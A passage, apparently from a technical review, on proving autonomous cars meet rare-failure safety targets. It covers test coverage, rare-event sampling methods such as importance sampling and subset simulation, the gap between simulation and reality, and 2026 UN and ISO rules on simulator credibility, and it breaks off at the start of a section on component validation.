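Suppose only the pedestrian's speed varies at the crosswalk, from 0 to 4 metres per second. If ten tests cover speeds from 1 to 2, the dispersion is 2, because a speed of 4 is 2 metres per second from the nearest test. The star discrepancy is 0.5, because all the tests fall in the lower half of the range. Spreading the ten tests evenly, at 0.2, 0.6 and so on up to 3.8, reduces the dispersion to 0.2 and raises the coverage to 95%.

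The 95% coverage applies only to speed. Suppose all ten tests took place in full daylight, and the testers now add light level as a second variable. Coverage drops from 95% to zero because almost the entire space now lies at light levels nobody tried, though the car is no more dangerous than before. Coverage was high only because the testers had left darkness out of the space, and no coverage measure can reveal a missing variable.

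Coverage also has limits within the chosen space. Tests at 2.2 and 2.6 metres per second would miss a fault that appears only between 2.3 and 2.5. The number of tests needed to close such gaps grows quickly, since ten values for each of ten variables make 10 billion combinations. Both measures also treat all parts of the space alike, however likely they are in traffic. Some testers instead measure the states that the simulation reaches, but many states may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never come close to 1. Corso and colleagues suggest stopping when further tests hardly increase the coverage, but this could also happen because the search is stuck.

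### A critique of driving-system tests

Any conclusion drawn from coverage assumes that a car that passes one test would also pass similar ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked two properties that conventional testing takes for granted. The first, rationality, means that a system that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it. The second, determinacy, means that a system that completes a manoeuvre from some starting point would also complete it from any intermediate point along the way.

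If a car can stop for a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead but sometimes hits one who appears at 30 metres, a pass at 20 metres is no evidence that the car will pass at 30. Even a dense grid of successful tests would then be evidence only about the exact cases the testers ran. The eight autopilots may not represent the software in commercial robotaxis, but a manufacturer who relies on test coverage would have to show that its own system behaves more consistently.

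Li and colleagues also argue that many test methods give wrong verdicts. False rejection occurs when a test requires the car to do something impossible. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs almost 8 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If a simulated pedestrian jumps out 5 metres ahead, a collision isn't evidence that the driving software is bad, unless the car could have swerved or should have slowed earlier. Tests built only to create extreme situations often have this fault, whether the scenes come from recorded traffic, hand-written rules or machine-learning models.

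False acceptance occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish good driving from bad. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without any change. A careful car and a reckless one both succeed. They conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots, and recommend designing autopilots to be rational and deterministic from the start.

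AST partly addresses this criticism because it favors likely failures over extreme ones. False rejection is still possible, since Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the crashes in two of the three crosswalk scenarios.

Searching can still serve a more modest purpose. The Stanford AI Lab post, which predates the critique, describes found failures as a way for engineers to understand flaws and correct them in the next version. The car that ignored pedestrians on the kerb had a defect regardless of how evenly the tests covered the space, and its designers could fix it without estimating overall safety. A false rejection takes them some hours to analyse. Errors are more serious for an assessor deciding on approval, because a false acceptance can put an unsafe car on the road. Before counting a collision against the car, the assessor would also need to replay it to confirm that it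 happens again, and check that a car with those brakes and tyres could have avoided it.

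## Estimating how often the system fails

A search can show that the crosswalk car sometimes hits a pedestrian, but the claim is that it does so fewer than once in 10 million encounters. The simplest way to test this claim is to draw encounters at random from the disturbance model $p(x)$, simulate each one and count the collisions.

Suppose the car's failure probability is exactly at the limit $p_0$. The chance that $N$ independent runs all end safely is then $(1-p_0)^N$. For 95% confidence, the engineer chooses $N$ so that this chance is at most 5%:

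$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 10^{-7}$, the formula gives about 30 million runs without a collision. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) use the same formula for their own safety criterion in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, and require the starting conditions to be independent draws.

The test often fails cars that are safer than required. A car with half the permitted collision rate would average 1.5 collisions in 30 million runs, so it would have none, and pass, only 22% of the time. An engineer who expects this can plan a longer test that allows one collision, which takes about 47 million runs. The engineer has to choose the plan before seeing any results, because someone who extends the test after each collision will eventually get a pass.

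Thirty million runs are expensive but possible. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of a commercial truck's planning software. At that speed, 30 million runs would take 45 years on one machine, or about 16 days on a thousand, and would cost roughly 470,000 dollars at the paper's cloud price. The developer would have to repeat them for the next software version. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that even millions of runs with the real software would be too slow on a computing cluster, and calls for more sophisticated sampling.

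### The choice of bound

The 2021 survey would lead a reader to a much larger number. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues print a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $N \approx 1.8 \times 10^{14}$, about six million times as many runs as before for the same car and level of confidence. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for results that vary as much as possible, as they would if half the runs failed, but the results of a nearly safe car hardly vary. The simpler calculation uses the fact that each run either fails or doesn't, with a small probability of failure, so $N$ grows with $1/p_0$ instead of $1/p_0^2$.

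The choice of bound matters much less for a failure limit of 1 in 10 (29 runs, against 185 with Hoeffding). A developer who relied on Hoeffding for a limit of 1 in 10 million would conclude that the claim was impossible to test.

Measuring the failure probability takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. For a relative standard error of $\epsilon$, plain sampling needs about $1/(P_{\text{fail}}\,\epsilon^2)$ runs. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million and the engineer wants a relative standard error of 10%, plain sampling needs about 1 billion runs, of which about 100 would end in a collision.

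### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those billion runs are uneventful. Importance sampling draws encounters from a different distribution $q(x)$, called the proposal, under which collisions are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x).$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it is now an average over runs from the proposal. The engineer can therefore estimate it from $N$ such runs:

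$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,I(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ reduces the influence of each collision by as much as the proposal exaggerated its frequency.

Suppose one pedestrian in a million sprints into the road, and the car hits a tenth of the sprinters and nobody else. The true collision rate is then $10^{-7}$. The proposal distribution makes half of all pedestrians sprint, so each sprinter has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 sprinters and 50 collisions, and the estimate is $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-7}$, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 500 million runs to reach the same precision.

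The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions, as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The ideal proposal would generate only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$ and where all the failures are, so practical algorithms approximate it.

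### Learning where the failures are

The cross-entropy method starts with a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the parameters in rounds. Suppose pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The algorithm simulates a batch of runs and keeps those that came closest to a collision, usually 1% to 20% of the batch. If these are the runs with the fastest tenth of pedestrians, their average speed is about 1.9 metres per second, and the algorithm centres the next batch there. From the second round on, it also weights the runs to keep track of their real probabilities. It repeats this until enough runs end in collisions.

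A single bell curve fits the failures poorly if the car hits both people who run and people who walk slowly. The 2025 paper *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compared failures from a cross-entropy sampler with those from plain sampling. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy sampler produced too few failures at both ends of the range and far too many of a rare kind in the middle. In another scenario, it scored 0.64 on a measure of how well the samples matched the true failures, while a diffusion model, which can represent more complicated distributions, scored 0.89.

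Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The algorithm simulates a batch of random encounters and sorts them by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. Suppose the closest tenth all come within 4 metres. It discards the others, copies the survivors until the batch is full again, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes an encounter back beyond 4 metres. Perhaps a tenth of the new batch comes within 2.5 metres, and so on down to contact. The failure probability is the product of the fractions:

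$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(d<4)\times P(d<2.5 \mid d<4)\times\cdots$$

For a true rate of 1 in 10 million, splitting takes seven levels of 0.1 each. A fraction of 0.1 estimated from $N$ samples has a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$. Over seven levels the variances add up to about $63/N$, so a relative error of 10% requires $63/N = 0.01$, or $N = 6{,}300$. The total is about 44,000 runs, compared with 1 billion for plain sampling. If the failure were ten times rarer, splitting would need about 58,000 runs and plain sampling 10 billion. *SCARCE* (2026) likewise contrasts computation that grows with the logarithm of $1/P_{\text{fail}}$ with computation that grows with $1/P_{\text{fail}}$ itself.

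The idealized figure of 44,000 runs assumes that the samples at each level are independent, but copies of the same survivor start out identical. Random changes have to move them well apart, and each change needs a new simulation. With ten changes per copy, the total rises to about 384,000 runs, which is still a large saving. The method also assumes that distance is a good guide to danger at every level. A pedestrian who will turn back in front of the car may look safe until the last second, and the algorithm may discard all such encounters in the first round. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when a system can fail in several separate ways, the samples can become trapped in one region and give an inaccurate estimate. They address this by choosing the levels so that samples survive in several directions.

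State-dependent sampling chooses each disturbance according to the situation at that moment. If disturbance $x$ takes the simulation from state $s$ to state $s'$, the ideal choice is

$$q(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s')}{P_{\text{fail}}(s)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian halfway across the road walks on 99% of the time, with a 1 in a million chance of being hit later, and turns back 1% of the time, with a 300 in a million chance. The total risk from this point is about 4 in a million, and three quarters of it comes from turning back. The sampler should therefore make the pedestrian turn back in about 75% of runs. The formula requires the failure probability from every state, which the algorithm can only approximate. Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), found this approach more efficient than baseline importance sampling, but possibly limited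 by the number of states.

### A pass that should have been a fail

Suppose the crosswalk car has two weaknesses. Its probability per encounter of hitting a sprinter is $4 \times 10^{-8}$, and its probability of hitting someone who turns back is $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The total is $2 \times 10^{-7}$, twice the limit. If the sampler finds the sprinters but misses the people who turn back, its estimate settles at $4 \times 10^{-8}$, less than half the limit. With a standard error of 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $3.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$. The developer therefore reports that the car passes comfortably, even though its true failure probability is five times the estimate.

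More runs will usually make the interval narrower around the wrong value. The usual diagnostics may not help either. One is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

here taken over the runs that failed. It gives the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative. If 99 collisions have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because one run dominates the estimate. Corso and colleagues treat large weights and a small effective sample size as signs of a bad proposal. But if the sampler found 1,000 sprinters with similar weights, the effective sample size is close to 1,000 and nothing looks wrong. The missing collisions have no weights.

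Restarting the sampler from new random starting points can reveal a missed failure, but every restart may miss it too. If each has a 10% chance of finding it, ten restarts will all miss it 35% of the time. If the distance score prevents every restart from finding failures that involve people who turn back, the ten restarts can agree because they all missed those failures.

Another precaution is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary distribution $p(x)$, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does. If a share $\alpha$ of the runs comes from the learned proposal, no weight can exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose the developer makes 200,000 runs, half of them ordinary. The chance that any of the ordinary runs hits a person who turns back is 1.6%. That run would have a weight of 2 and add $2/200{,}000 = 10^{-5}$ to the estimate, a hundred times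 the limit. The estimator is still unbiased, because a 1.6% chance of adding $10^{-5}$ contributes the missing $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ on average. But a developer who runs it once will almost certainly see the low figure.

The mixture does allow an honest confidence bound. The usual formulas for counting failures don't apply to weighted runs, so the paper derives another:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

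which holds with confidence $1-\beta$. Here $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ the variance of the weighted results. The bound converged faster than the standard one in an adaptive cruise control benchmark. For the crosswalk claim, though, the last term alone would require at least 86 million runs at 95% confidence, or 172 million with an even mixture. Plain sampling needs 30 million if there are no collisions. Most of the spectacular savings from importance sampling therefore apply to the estimate, and a guarantee that also covers undiscovered failures can use up all of them.

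Knowledge from outside the sampler gives better protection. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes a method that can start from sets of known failures, one for each kind. If a developer's falsification search had already found the failures involving people who turn back, the developer could supply those. The estimate would still leave out any failures that neither the search nor the sampler had found.

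### Estimates for real driving software

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners had installed in more than 4,500 cars. All three worked at Trustworthy AI, which makes the TrustworthySearch API. They tested OpenPilot in the CARLA driving simulator, on a kilometre of highway with five other vehicles. They varied the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour, which they modelled on recorded traffic. Each run lasted at most ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the total includes some extremely near misses.

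The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, or 1 in 1,250 miles. To check their method, the team also made about 160,000 plain runs. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with plain sampling on the same budget, but plain sampling worked better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Under the ideal calculation with levels of 0.1, the gain would be about 70 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The gain in the real simulator was much smaller, perhaps because the copies stayed too similar. The team then trained a generative model on the failures found by splitting and used it as a proposal for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 100.

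The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was glaring sun or rain and whether the vehicles' speeds differed a little or a lot. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly registered high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. The absolute failure rate is less informative, because the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and the team didn't model the driver-monitoring system. OpenPilot also failed a thousand times as often as the crosswalk claim allows, so the study doesn't test the method at the failure rates a certificate would require.

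Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, came much closer to those rates. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. Most of the time the other vehicles drive as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and weighting the results afterwards corrects for this. Because crashes are so rare, ordinary training data contain almost no useful signal, so the team removed every moment when no crash was near. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with the full data.

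On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, the car crashed in $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ of ordinary tests. The target precision was 30% either side of the estimate, at 90% confidence. Plain sampling needed $1.9 \times 10^8$ tests to reach it, while the trained traffic needed $9.1 \times 10^4$ on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The team also ran 234 million plain tests as a check, which is rarely done for systems this safe. At the measured rate, those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could hardly have detected an error smaller than about 25%, and it is even less sensitive to errors in the rate of each crash type.

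Comparison with the plain runs also exposed a bad estimator in a variant of the method, in which the network learned from data it generated with its current behaviour. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate was too low.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks while its computer received simulated traffic. The estimates reached the 30% precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Feng and colleagues estimated that reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would take more than 20 million tests on each track. Nobody could drive that many, so the track estimates could not be checked independently as the simulation estimates were. The experiments varied the road layout and the other vehicles but left out weather and most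 other conditions.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes an assessment that includes a crash-rate test of this kind. The test's result depends on how often simulated drivers make mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tunes these error rates to real crash statistics, assuming that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which the paper acknowledges is only locally true.

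### What newer estimators add

Recent work focuses on problems with many variables and several kinds of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with a mixture of proposals whose parts can cover different failures. The method accurately estimated probabilities from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$, and its advantage over two older methods grew as failures became rarer. The examples were general reliability problems that did not involve vehicles, and the lowest failure probability was a hundred times the crosswalk limit.

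Practitioners involved in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of automated-driving tests, said they already used methods like subset simulation in their own scenario testing. They named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

Warner and colleagues tested two failure-finding algorithms on a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs without either algorithm, which on its own supports only the claim that the failure probability is below about 1 in 670. Adaptive stress testing, trained beforehand, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its failures all followed a similar pattern. A diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs, and these were more varied and more likely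 to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time. The paper gives no failure probability for the truck. The diffusion model could perhaps serve as a proposal distribution for estimating one, but the noise model describes the largest errors a specification would permit, not those of an actual sensor.

### Why search runs don't count as tests

The same truck in the same manoeuvre had failure rates of 0%, 3% and 95%. Only the plain runs give a direct estimate of how often it would crash, because only they were sampled from $p(x)$. The other two percentages measure how well an algorithm provokes collisions.

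If a search algorithm finds no collision in 30 million encounters, the developer can't claim as much as they could from 30 million random runs, even though the algorithm was designed to look for crashes. The calculation at the start of this section requires every run to have the same chance of failure, regardless of the runs before it, but a search chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones. If the search got stuck early on, the 30 million runs may all be minor variations of one harmless encounter.

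To get a valid estimate, the developer can use the search to build a proposal distribution, then freeze it and draw a new set of independent, weighted runs from it. The developer should set the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the estimate looks good makes it too low. The software also has to stay the same throughout. If a collision occurs after 20 million clean runs and the engineers repair the fault, the count for the new version restarts at zero. The new version also needs newly drawn encounters, because the engineers designed the repair around one of the old ones.

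## Showing that the simulator represents the real world

Even a flawless estimate of the crosswalk car's failure probability in simulation holds on the street only if the simulator reproduces how the car, its sensors and other people behave, and if the disturbance model $p(x)$ gives dangerous situations their real-world frequency. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct errors in the simulator or the disturbance model.

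*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that differences between simulated and real runs can mislead testers. A simulator that is more benign than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that never occur in reality, which engineers then waste time on.

### Where the errors come from

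| Source of error | Example at the crosswalk | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle physics | The simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops from 25 mph in 7.8 metres. On a wet road the real car manages 6, and needs 10.4 metres. | Brake tests on a track |
| Sensor rendering | The simulated camera has no glare, so the software detects the pedestrian too early. | Recording a real scene and rendering the same one |
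| Behaviour of other road users | Simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway. | Recordings of real crosswalks |
| Frequency of rare conditions | Rainy nights make up 3% of encounters, not 1%. | Weather and traffic records |
| Events nobody modelled | Another vehicle throws a person into the lane. | None beforehand |

Misjudging how often a condition occurs can make the estimate wrong even if every simulated run is accurate. In the earlier example, the car hit the pedestrian in 50 of every 10 million encounters on rainy nights and in 0.4 of every 10 million other encounters. If rainy nights make up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the overall rate rises from 0.9 to 1.9 in 10 million, almost twice the limit. This error is the easiest to fix, because the developer can recalculate the total with the right percentages without new runs.

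Sensor errors are harder to judge. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real camera image next to a comparable simulated one that differs in overall appearance, road markings, and the look of vehicles and road users. It is impossible to tell from the images alone whether these differences change how the car drives, because the software may be unaffected by an obvious difference, yet a neural network's output may change in response to one that no human would notice.

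### Why a close match is not close enough

Let $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{sim}}$ be the probability distributions of complete runs on the street and in the simulator. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of runs $A$:

$$\delta = \max_A \left|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right|.$$

The failing runs $F$ are one such set, so

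$$P_{\text{real}}(F) \le P_{\text{sim}}(F) + \delta.$$

If the simulated failure probability is $4 \times 10^{-8}$, the crosswalk claim follows as long as $\delta$ is below $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Even with a simulated failure probability of zero, $\delta$ would have to be below $10^{-7}$.

Checking this takes tens of millions of real encounters. Suppose the simulator is perfect, except that one real encounter in 10 million ends in a kind of collision that it never produces. The distance is then exactly $10^{-7}$, and a developer can discover it by observation only by seeing one of these collisions. After 10 million real encounters, the developer still has a 37% chance of having seen none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30 million encounters, or 60 million miles at one encounter every two miles. A developer with that much real driving could count the collisions directly and wouldn't need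 the simulator to support the claim.

The requirement is also much stricter than it needs to be. Suppose real walking speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.41 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the simulator uses the same curve with a mean of 1.40. The total variation distance is about 1.3%, or 130,000 times the limit, though a difference of one centimetre per second hardly changes how often the car hits anyone. The distance is so large because total variation includes differences between harmless encounters, which make up nearly all encounters.

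### Ways round the problem

One option is to assume a value for the gap. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) adds an assumed gap to the simulated failure probability to get an upper limit on the real one. This can work for a warehouse robot that is allowed to drop one parcel in twenty, because a gap of one percentage point uses only a fifth of that 5% allowance. For the crosswalk claim, the developer would have to assume a gap below $10^{-7}$, which is almost as strong an assumption as the claim itself.

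**Bounded likelihood ratios.** The developer can instead limit the relative error. If no failing run is more than $K$ times as likely on the street as in the simulator, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(F) \le K\,P_{\text{sim}}(F).$$

With $K = 5$, a simulated failure probability below $2 \times 10^{-8}$ is enough. Splitting can estimate a probability this small with little extra computation. The small error in mean walking speed is also harmless here, because for speeds up to 4 metres per second it makes no pedestrian more than 1.33 times as likely in reality as in the model.

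An error in the spread of speeds is much worse. If the real standard deviation is 0.33 but the simulator uses 0.30, with the same mean, a person running at 4 metres per second is about 600 times as likely on the street as in the simulator. Recordings contain very few such runners, so the developer has to assume a shape for that part of the distribution. No finite $K$ is large enough for a failure that the simulator can't produce.

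A team can run paired tests, which repeat the same scenario in the simulator and in reality, and use the differences to correct the simulated result. For example, a robot might move the same red box from the same starting position in both. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes SureSim, a method that uses paired tests this way.

Suppose a real robot succeeds in 80% of trials. With 100 real trials alone, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 4 percentage points. If the simulator gives the wrong result in five of those trials, with false successes and false failures about equally common, adding a very large number of simulated trials reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points. Reaching that precision without the simulator would take about 320 real trials.

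Pairing simulated and real encounters reduces the testing needed far less at the crosswalk. In almost every pair, nothing will happen in either encounter, and showing that the outcomes differ less than once in 10 million encounters takes about 30 million pairs without a difference. Matching the pairs is also difficult because a real pedestrian can't repeat a simulated hesitation exactly.

Chen and Weng's own method doesn't need pairs. Before each real trial, it uses a bank of simulators to bet against every candidate value of the robot's average performance. If the imaginary wealth from betting against a value grows twentyfold, the method rejects that value with 95% confidence. Only real outcomes change the wealth, so a bad simulator can widen the final confidence interval but not invalidate it. In experiments on artificial data and real robot tests, the intervals were on average 52% narrower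 than those from existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer samples.

The betting rules limit what this can do for rare failures. Each bet has to leave some wealth even if it loses, so when the method bets against a failure probability $\mu$, a trial without a failure multiplies the wealth by less than $1/(1-\mu)$. Rejecting $\mu$ after $N$ clean trials therefore requires

$$(1-\mu)^{-N} > 20.$$

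For $\mu = 10^{-7}$, $N$ is again about 30 million. Even a perfect bank of simulators would not reduce this number, because the method uses only real outcomes as evidence.

Developers can also test parts of the simulator separately. If 60 real stops from 25 mph on dry asphalt are all as short as the simulator predicts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops under those conditions would be that short. Similar tests can check the simulator's prediction of how far away the camera detects a pedestrian in rain. None of these tests can show a failure rate anywhere near as low as 1 in 10 million, so the developer has to rely on the simulator to combine the parts correctly.

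*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds this step unresolved. It compares five frameworks for judging simulations and concludes that they all assess single models, not combinations of models. A brake model and a camera model may each be accurate while their combination is wrong. For example, hard braking tips the front of a car down, which changes the camera's view just when the pedestrian is closest.

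**Conservative models.** A developer can add a margin for the simulator's error to the safety property. If the simulated gap between car and pedestrian is never wrong by more than half a metre, the developer can count every run with a gap below half a metre as a collision. This raises the estimated collision rate, but the real rate cannot exceed it as long as the error stays within half a metre and the disturbance model is right.

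It is difficult to justify a claim that a machine will never differ from its model by more than a given margin. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) derives a margin from $N$ sampled comparisons between the two. The margin covers all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$. Setting $\epsilon$ to $10^{-7}$ and the confidence to 95% requires about 30 million comparisons. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the margin vary with the machine's state and control input, so a car could have a larger margin at high speed than at low speed. But this margin covers the average response, so a single skid could exceed it.

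Physical limits can justify a margin better than sampling can, because they also hold in situations that nobody tested. For example, friction between tyres and road limits how hard any car can brake, though no comparable law limits when a pedestrian might turn round.

### What comparisons with reality have found

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, selected from 4,195 publications. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Although 94% report some validation or measurement, only 61 studies report results on more than one of sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't necessarily show whether a given simulation error changed a test result. Most of this research therefore helps developers build better simulators but gives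 an assessor little reason to trust a particular passing result.

The studies that compare test results give reason for caution. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driver-assistance system. In one of the studies they reviewed, Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical vehicle with its digital twin (a virtual copy). Crashing a small vehicle costs little, but agreement between a small vehicle and its twin doesn't establish that a full-size car would match its own simulator.

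Other designs isolate one source of error. One team compared real and simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, while keeping the scene and the movement of objects the same. Any difference then had to come from the sensor model. A platform called AD-VILS combines a real vehicle and its driving computer with simulated traffic and sensor data. Feng and colleagues' track tests, described in the previous section, also used a real car among simulated vehicles. Tests with a real car in simulated traffic can reveal errors in how a simulator models steering and braking, but not in how it models a camera's view of the traffic.

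The evidence from robots is similarly limited. Dawson and Fan's test with a laboratory arm confirmed one predicted failure. Chen and Weng's robot tests show that simulators can narrow an interval around average performance, but not that they can predict very rare failures.

Even a larger comparison would fall well short of supporting the crosswalk claim. Suppose a team draws 40 scenarios at random, runs each on a track and in the simulator, and gets the same verdict from both every time. With 95% confidence, the track and simulator would disagree in fewer than 7.2% of such scenarios. This would be good evidence that the simulator is useful for finding faults, but the 7.2% limit is 720,000 times the permitted collision rate.

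### How credibility is now assessed

Standards bodies and regulators ask for simulator credibility, meaning documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for a stated purpose. They don't require proof that the simulator matches reality to within $10^{-7}$.

In June 2026, countries adopted new UN rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules legally require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, and show that each test environment is credible and fit for its purpose, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

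Earlier rules took a similar approach. The UN regulation on driver control assistance has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains, the linked programs that make up a simulation. The EU's 2022 rules for automated driving also cover credibility. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* summarises the EU requirements as covering the team's experience, proofs and traceable documentation. It describes them as a useful baseline, but "general and qualitative" and aimed more at compliance than at scientific rigour.

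Many details of the UN system were still unsettled in 2026. *GlobalAutoRegs' Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on applying the new rules, which was due to be refined further in September. GlobalAutoRegs also lists outstanding issues from separate talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN regulations: credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and assessors' qualifications. An assessor would need answers on uncertainties and safety margins to decide how far a real collision rate might exceed a simulated one.

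ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out a common method for qualifying simulators used to test automated vehicles. Highways News reported its publication on 5 November 2026. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less consensus than a full international standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

The specification qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, its development process, and its use. For the crosswalk car, an assessor might check whether simulated stops match real ones, whether the developer controls changes to the software, and whether the test engineers stay within the conditions for which the simulator was validated. The specification can support an application under Regulation No. 185, but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed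 to the specification, welcomed it but hoped it would come to cover the latest simulation methods.

### What an assessor should reject

Whichever framework applies, an assessor would have good reason to reject a simulated failure probability in any of these cases:

- The validation covers different conditions from the claim. Brake tests on dry asphalt don't support a collision rate for rainy nights.
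- The developer tuned the simulator and checked it with the same recordings. A simulator can reproduce the data that shaped it and be wrong everywhere else.
- The evidence shows only that the images look realistic, not that the car drives the same way in both worlds.
- The developer reports only an average error. A simulator that is wrong by 10 centimetres on average may be wrong by a metre in emergency stops, when most of the danger arises.
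- The developer chose the size of the gap, or the value of $K$, without measurements or a physical argument.
- The simulator has changed since the validation, or the same inputs and random seed give a collision in one run and none in the next.

A simulator can pass all these checks and still lack events that nobody modelled, because the validation data lacks them too. An assessor can at least ask the developer to list what it knowingly left out and why. Leaving out snow is reasonable if the car never operates in it, but after the San Francisco crash of 2023 it is much harder to defend leaving out people whom another vehicle throws into the car's lane.

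## Validating components and combining the results

A whole-system test needs a simulator that accurately models the car, its sensors and everyone around it. Engineers can avoid some of this modeling by testing components separately. They can run a pedestrian detector on recorded images without simulating any driving, and test the braking software without rendering any images. Compositional validation combines such results into a conclusion about the whole car. Corso recommended it in 2022 as the complement to whole-system search.

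Testing components separately takes fewer resources, but it leaves out how they affect each other. How often a car crashes depends on its detector's error rate, but also on when the errors happen, how long they last and whether another component fails at the same moment.

### Finding where perception decides the outcome

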